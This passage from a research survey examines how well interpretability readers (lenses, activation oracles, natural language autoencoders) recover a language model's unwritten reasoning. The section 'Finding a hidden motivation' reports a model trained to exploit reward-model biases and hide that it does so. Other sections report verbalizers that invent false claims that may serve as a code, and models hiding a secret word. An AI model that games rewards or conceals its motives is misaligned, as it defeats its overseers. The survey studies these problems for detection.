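A concept can also be visible in the lens without being used. Across eight passages in different languages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish, so that task must have relied on information stored elsewhere. The lens was reading a correct copy that didn't affect the continuation.

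### What removing the word-linked part damages

To test how general this division is, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word-linked directions at each position in a band of layers. They kept the directions linked to words the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its ability to produce the answer.

The damage varied across 14 tasks. Even the heaviest version barely affected Claude's performance on MMLU multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a given text. Performance on two-hop reasoning fell to nearly zero, and performance on translation, summarising and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 model. On GSM8K, Claude did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. This suggests that the unwritten steps of grade-school maths depend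 heavily on word-linked content, which is encouraging for anyone trying to read them.

However, the removal may damage more than the concepts it targets. Word directions overlap with each other and with whatever else the state holds, so deleting ten of them can also remove information that has no word. The researchers compared the effect with that of removing random directions, but random directions are less likely to overlap with anything the model uses.

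The survival of MMLU performance doesn't show that the task needs no reasoning either. Claude may eliminate the wrong options by a process the lens can't translate into words. Gurnee and colleagues call such tasks "automatic" and suggest that independence from the J-space could be a working definition. They acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

That definition creates a problem for estimating the unread share. If a process counts as reasoning only when it passes through word-linked directions, a lens that reads those directions will miss very little reasoning. Counting characters would then be classed as automatic, even though a person would have to do it step by step. For a fair estimate, researchers have to decide which calculations count as reasoning before they see the lens's output, as they can with Liang and Pan's arithmetic chains.

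### Choosing the prompts

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. For their examples of unspoken reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the intermediate concept appeared in the lens before swapping it. If they checked the 90 prompts the same way, the comparison leaves out any question on which the model used a concept that the lens failed to find. The 61% would then apply only to concepts the lens can read, and the rate for all two-hop questions could be lower.

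The 50-question benchmark uses only intermediate concepts that are single tokens. The researchers tested the effect of this restriction with another 126 questions, whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but became much less reliable as the concepts got longer.

They also built a template lens that covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it, and the researchers averaged the model's states just before the word would appear. They then found the direction that best distinguishes those states from the rest:

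t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the overall average, Σ describes how the states vary, and λI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. This lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and it did about equally well on concepts of every length tested. Claude answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not.

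So some of what the Jacobian lens misses is an artefact of the tokenizer, and a longer word list can recover it. The template lens has faults too, including the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead to the answer. Its list still contains only words, so it wouldn't find a line length or a partial sum that the model stores in some other form. A further version uses a language model trained to propose whole phrases, making it more like the decoders that write sentences.

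### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic invited Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) to comment on the work. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly discusses a possible parallel to conscious access in the human brain, but two of their points also apply to readout tools. They suspect that the figure of 25 active concepts is too high because the method describes everything through output tokens, and several tokens may refer to facets of one thing. They also say that word-linked content may resemble people's explanations of their own behaviour, which can differ from what caused it. They cite earlier research in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

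The swaps partly answer the second point, since altering a mere explanation should not change the answer. But the additions that took place outside the word-linked part fit the concern well. A trace could contain the right results and still mislead readers about how the model reached them.

In the collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues repeated key results on three Claude models and released code for computing the lens, so other groups can test it on open-weight models.

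### From ordinary models to latent reasoning models

Claude has to choose a token at every position where it writes, and all of its work eventually has to become words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be why word-linked directions became the common format. A latent reasoning model is under less pressure to use word-linked directions, because between latent steps it needs only a format that its next step can use.

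Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, which may still lead them to use directions linked to words. The results from Claude give some reason to expect intermediate values linked to words in latent reasoning models too, but no reason to expect the same percentages.

The Jacobian lens could help answer this question, but researchers would have to adapt it. In an ordinary transformer, the final-layer state affects only the token chosen at its own position, so the lens at that layer is essentially the logit lens. In Coconut, that state is also the input to the next latent step, so it affects everything that follows. A Jacobian calculated through the remaining latent steps to the answer would capture these later effects, and it might detect values stored for later steps that the logit lens misses. None of the studies of Coconut and CODI described so far has calculated one.

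Researchers could use the same lens to test directly whether the remainder matters in CODI. They could average latent vectors by intermediate value, as the December 2025 project did, and take the difference between the averages for 16 and 18. They could then split that difference into a word-linked part and a remainder, and add each part separately to the latent states for the team problem. If the word-linked part changed the answer from 24 to 26 more often, the value would mostly affect the answer in a form that words can describe. If the remainder did so more often, a vocabulary projection could return the right number and still miss the form in which the model uses it.

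## Can a trained language-model reader close the gap?

A vocabulary projection can return "8" but not "8, still to be doubled". A reader that writes sentences could return both parts. Because it is a full language model, it may also read values stored in forms that a linear probe can't. But a reader this capable can compute an answer itself, or invent one, so its successes are harder to interpret than a linear probe's.

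### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The simplest version, Patchscopes, dates from 2024 and needs no training. A researcher copies a latent state from one run of a model into another run with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model complete the sentence. LatentQA, from the same year, trains a model to answer questions about latent states. Its training data come from conversations in which the assistant was given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The reader receives states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Researchers can check the answer because they chose the instruction.

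Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe. They trained readers on about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the states it receives. The question contains a placeholder for each state v, and the researchers add v to the placeholder's own state h after an early layer:

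h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives every v the same length as h, so one reader can accept states from different layers.

One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The prompts never mentioned the word, and the activation oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability tools. However, activation oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

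### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer (AV) receives a latent state h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises the average squared error

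L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a state as input. Claude therefore reads many text snippets and writes a short account of what a model might be considering at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these accounts from the matching states, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

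During the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial style.

The fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6–0.8 in the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. It grows roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. An independent replication on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.70, compared with the 0.75 that the replicators say Anthropic reached. They attribute the difference to using a fifth as many documents.

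Some descriptions capture information that influences the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to mention a mouse, reconstructed the model's internal state from each version, and added the difference to the real state. When this change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The method worked only about half the time, and replacing the real state with the edited reconstruction had no effect. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

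An arithmetic case is closer to the team problem. Researchers gave Claude a problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492, and Claude reported 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

### Finding a hidden motivation

Anthropic also gave the method to an AI auditor and had it investigate a version of Haiku 3.5. This version had learned from documents about a made-up research paper that the models that score AI answers share certain biases, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if it found this motivation behind the model's odd behaviour.

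According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the data that produced the motivation.

These percentages are shares of investigations, so they don't measure how much of the model's reasoning the descriptions recovered. The tool helped the auditor find the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring biases as a known phenomenon, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

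### What the other 25–30% might contain

A variance figure of 0.70 or 0.75 leaves 30% or 25% unexplained, but we can't treat this as the share of reasoning that the reader misses, because a value the model needs may account for very little of the variance, as in the two-coordinate example. If the second intermediate value in the team problem accounts for 2% of the variance, the unexplained part could include all of that 2% or none of it, so the reader could miss anywhere from 0 to 100% of this value.

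The figure also depends on which states the researchers include. They usually calculate it over a wide range of web text, where states vary with the topic, the style and the latest word. These features are nearly identical across versions of the team problem with different numbers. A reader that described only these features could therefore score well on web text but give the same description whether the intermediate value was 16 or 18.

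The explained 70–75% isn't necessarily well described either, because a high score requires only that the text give the reconstructor enough information to produce the right state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from Chalnev, who developed the same method independently. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that takes only about 10 bits, which a text's topic and last word could easily supply. Linear probes still classified the same states better than Chalnev's reader did. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as confirmation that the round trip from state to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

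### Adding Carthage, then adding falsehoods

The replication on Qwen tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial accounts. In the first experiment, the replicators added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every account, and the verbalizer learned to end every description this way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in under 100 steps, or about 12% of that stage. The replicators reported no separate reconstruction score for this run. They attribute the disappearance to the length limit on descriptions, since a sentence that is the same for every state uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

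They next had Claude work a love of Carthage into the accounts themselves. This was harder to remove, but the share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200.

These two results are reassuring, but the third is not. The replicators asked Claude to make every statement in its accounts false. At first this was a serious handicap. After the supervised stage, a reconstructor trained on the false accounts explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for one trained on normal accounts. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the gap:

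| Claude's initial accounts | Variance explained at the end | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Two readers can reconstruct states almost equally well even though both make few accurate claims and one makes about ten times as many as the other.

False descriptions may work so well partly because they contain a few true details. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop that ends with the word "wheat", Claude's false account placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages but gave the last word correctly. When the replicators kept only the final paragraph of each normal account, which describes the last token, the autoencoder reached 0.67. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, noticed the same division in the descriptions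 from Anthropic's released autoencoders, where the first two paragraphs describe the wider context and the last describes the token.

In a quick follow-up experiment, a reconstructor given the exact last 64 tokens of the text explained 81% of the variance, more than either autoencoder in the table. This makes the variance figure look even less informative because, as with SIPIT, recovering the prompt would be enough for a high score.

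The false statements may also work as a code. If the verbalizer mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn that the villages stand for the textiles. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such codes developed consistently in artificial tests where the researchers knew the true content of each state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't depend much on exact wording. But this test can't rule out a code made of false content, because a false detail such as "Portuguese fishing villages" keeps its meaning in French.

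### Invented details

Most of these figures come from a small model and a small training set, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. The replicators report that 64% of its claims about a text's themes are accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about people or things mentioned and 24% of its claims about specific details. It explains only 61% of the variance, which is less than the Qwen autoencoder explains, even though the Qwen autoencoder was right 7.6% of the time. The graders and texts differed, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to suggest that the variance figure is a poor guide to accuracy.

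The errors are often close to the truth. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus autoencoder named a relevant source that the passage didn't mention. But in a readout of reasoning, such errors may be as bad as larger ones. A description that correctly identified a word problem about a growing team but wrongly gave the intermediate value as 15 would be useless for checking the arithmetic.

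Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two ways to identify more reliable claims. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this test is noisy for individual claims. Neither check applies directly to claims about the model's thinking, because the researchers could verify only claims about the text. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

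It is unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the replication, accuracy fell by almost two-thirds during reinforcement learning, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) also reports an increase in unsupported details. That paper proposes training the reconstructor to predict the range of states compatible with a description instead of a single best guess. This slowed the increase in three model families.

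*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds a direct reward for accuracy in the last 50 steps of training. A judge model checked the descriptions' claims against the text, and training rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can check claims only against the text, so this method gives no direct incentive to be right about an intermediate value that the text never states.

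### Reading the state or answering from the prompt

Even a correct description may not reflect the model's own computation. If a state shows that the prompt mentioned the United States, a reader model can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, whether or not the model under study had computed it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it can be obtained from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They began with six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reader trained with LatentQA scored 64% on average and Patchscopes scored 38%. The same Llama model also scored 64% when it received only the text and the question, without latent states,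 so success on these questions is not evidence of privileged information.

They next trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the latent states at one layer, and gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model averaged 64% across the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the trained reader using states from the same layer. The states evidently contain enough of the prompt to explain the reader's performance. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this problem also makes activation oracles hard to evaluate.

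A fairer test needs facts that the prompt doesn't contain and the reader doesn't know. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of made-up people, gave it prompts about them, and had readers answer questions about their countries, favourite foods and so on. In one version the facts fitted stereotypes about each person's name. In another the researchers shuffled the facts among people, and in a third the answers themselves were invented words. The average scores over six attributes were:

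| Facts the model had learned | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. The 12% for Patchscopes is probably inflated, because the method gets one attempt per layer of the reader and counts as correct if any attempt succeeds.

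Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the reader instead of the model. A faithful reader should score 0%, since the model's states can't contain facts it never learned. The readers scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the attribute and method. Chance may explain part of these scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the readers were still attributing knowledge to a model that didn't have it.

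The zeros on invented facts are harder to interpret, because a model can have a fact in its weights without retrieving it when it processes a person's name. In that case, the fact isn't in the state for a reader to recover.

### Tests that the prompt alone can't pass

Other experiments show that readers can recover some information from the states. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled biographies. Their activation oracles were trained to read the original model, not the fine-tuned copy, so they hadn't learned the facts. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and the one for Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their states may not have contained the facts very reliably.

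Subtraction is another way to remove the influence of the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through a model with a secret word and through the original model, then gave the verbalizer the difference between the two states. Most of what the states encode about the prompt should cancel out. The verbalizer's descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the models.

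A researcher can also add content to a state directly. Bazzani and Mossing injected vectors for 58 concepts and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. Recognition improved for most of training. The equivalent for latent reasoning would be to insert a different intermediate value without changing the question.

Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen3-8B infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when given the verbalizer's descriptions of its own states than when given the text itself. The descriptions evidently provide something that Qwen can't easily report when asked. However, the verbalizer may have inferred the answers itself from traces of writing style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences that go beyond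 the state it receives.

The same concern applies to the audit. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motivation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the made-up research paper. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the motivation is real either way, but it means the descriptions don't prove that the knowledge was present in each state. Repeating the audit with a verbalizer that started from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would help settle whether it was.

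### Unwritten reasoning on mathematics problems

Two evaluations come close to measuring how much reasoning these readers recover. In both, a model must answer a mathematics problem immediately, and the researchers read its internal state just before the answer.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* used about 900 easier competition problems and checked the descriptions for sensible methods and intermediate calculations. For autoencoders on open-weight models, its answer is "possibly, but definitely not reliably", partly because the reconstructions seem too imprecise to track small differences, and the details of the reasoning might be that small.

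Bazzani and Mossing used a harder set of problems and had a judge model look for a plausible technique, such as a particular formula. The score rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that describing the method does little to help reconstruct the state, so the verbalizer gradually replaces that description with details that help more. If so, raising the variance explained from 0.70 towards 1 could make the descriptions less useful for reading reasoning.

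A verbalizer could recover the problem from the state and then guess a plausible technique, which isn't necessarily the one the model used. These scores may therefore overstate how much reasoning the descriptions reveal. They may also understate it if a model used an unusual method that the judge didn't recognise.

### No results yet for latent reasoning models

No published study seems to have applied an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder to Coconut, CODI or a looped model such as Huginn. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An autoencoder for Claude generates about 500 tokens for each state, which is impractical for long transcripts, but CODI has only six latent steps per problem.

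Training the verbalizer is more of a problem. In an ordinary model, different text precedes each state, so Claude can write a different account for each one. CODI's six latent steps all follow the same question, so Claude would have the same text to work from each time. Researchers could use the gold trace to write different accounts, but the verbalizer might then learn to solve the problem and output the expected steps instead of reading them from the latent states.

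The reconstructor may not suit latent steps either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's state comes from reading a prompt that contains the description, and that a learned map must then convert it into the target state. A state that CODI produces after several steps without words may be harder to rebuild this way.

The models are also small, and GPT-2 Small would probably write poor descriptions of its own states. Using a larger model as the reader isn't a simple solution. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from another family, to read Llama's states, it scored 0–20% on the six kinds of question, compared with 41–84% for a Llama reader.

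If someone trains such a reader for CODI, they could test it on the team problem. They would replace the latent state that holds 16 with the average state from problems where the value is 18, leave the question unchanged, and compare the reader's descriptions before and after. A reader that uses the state should switch to 18, while one that solves the problem from the question would still return 16.
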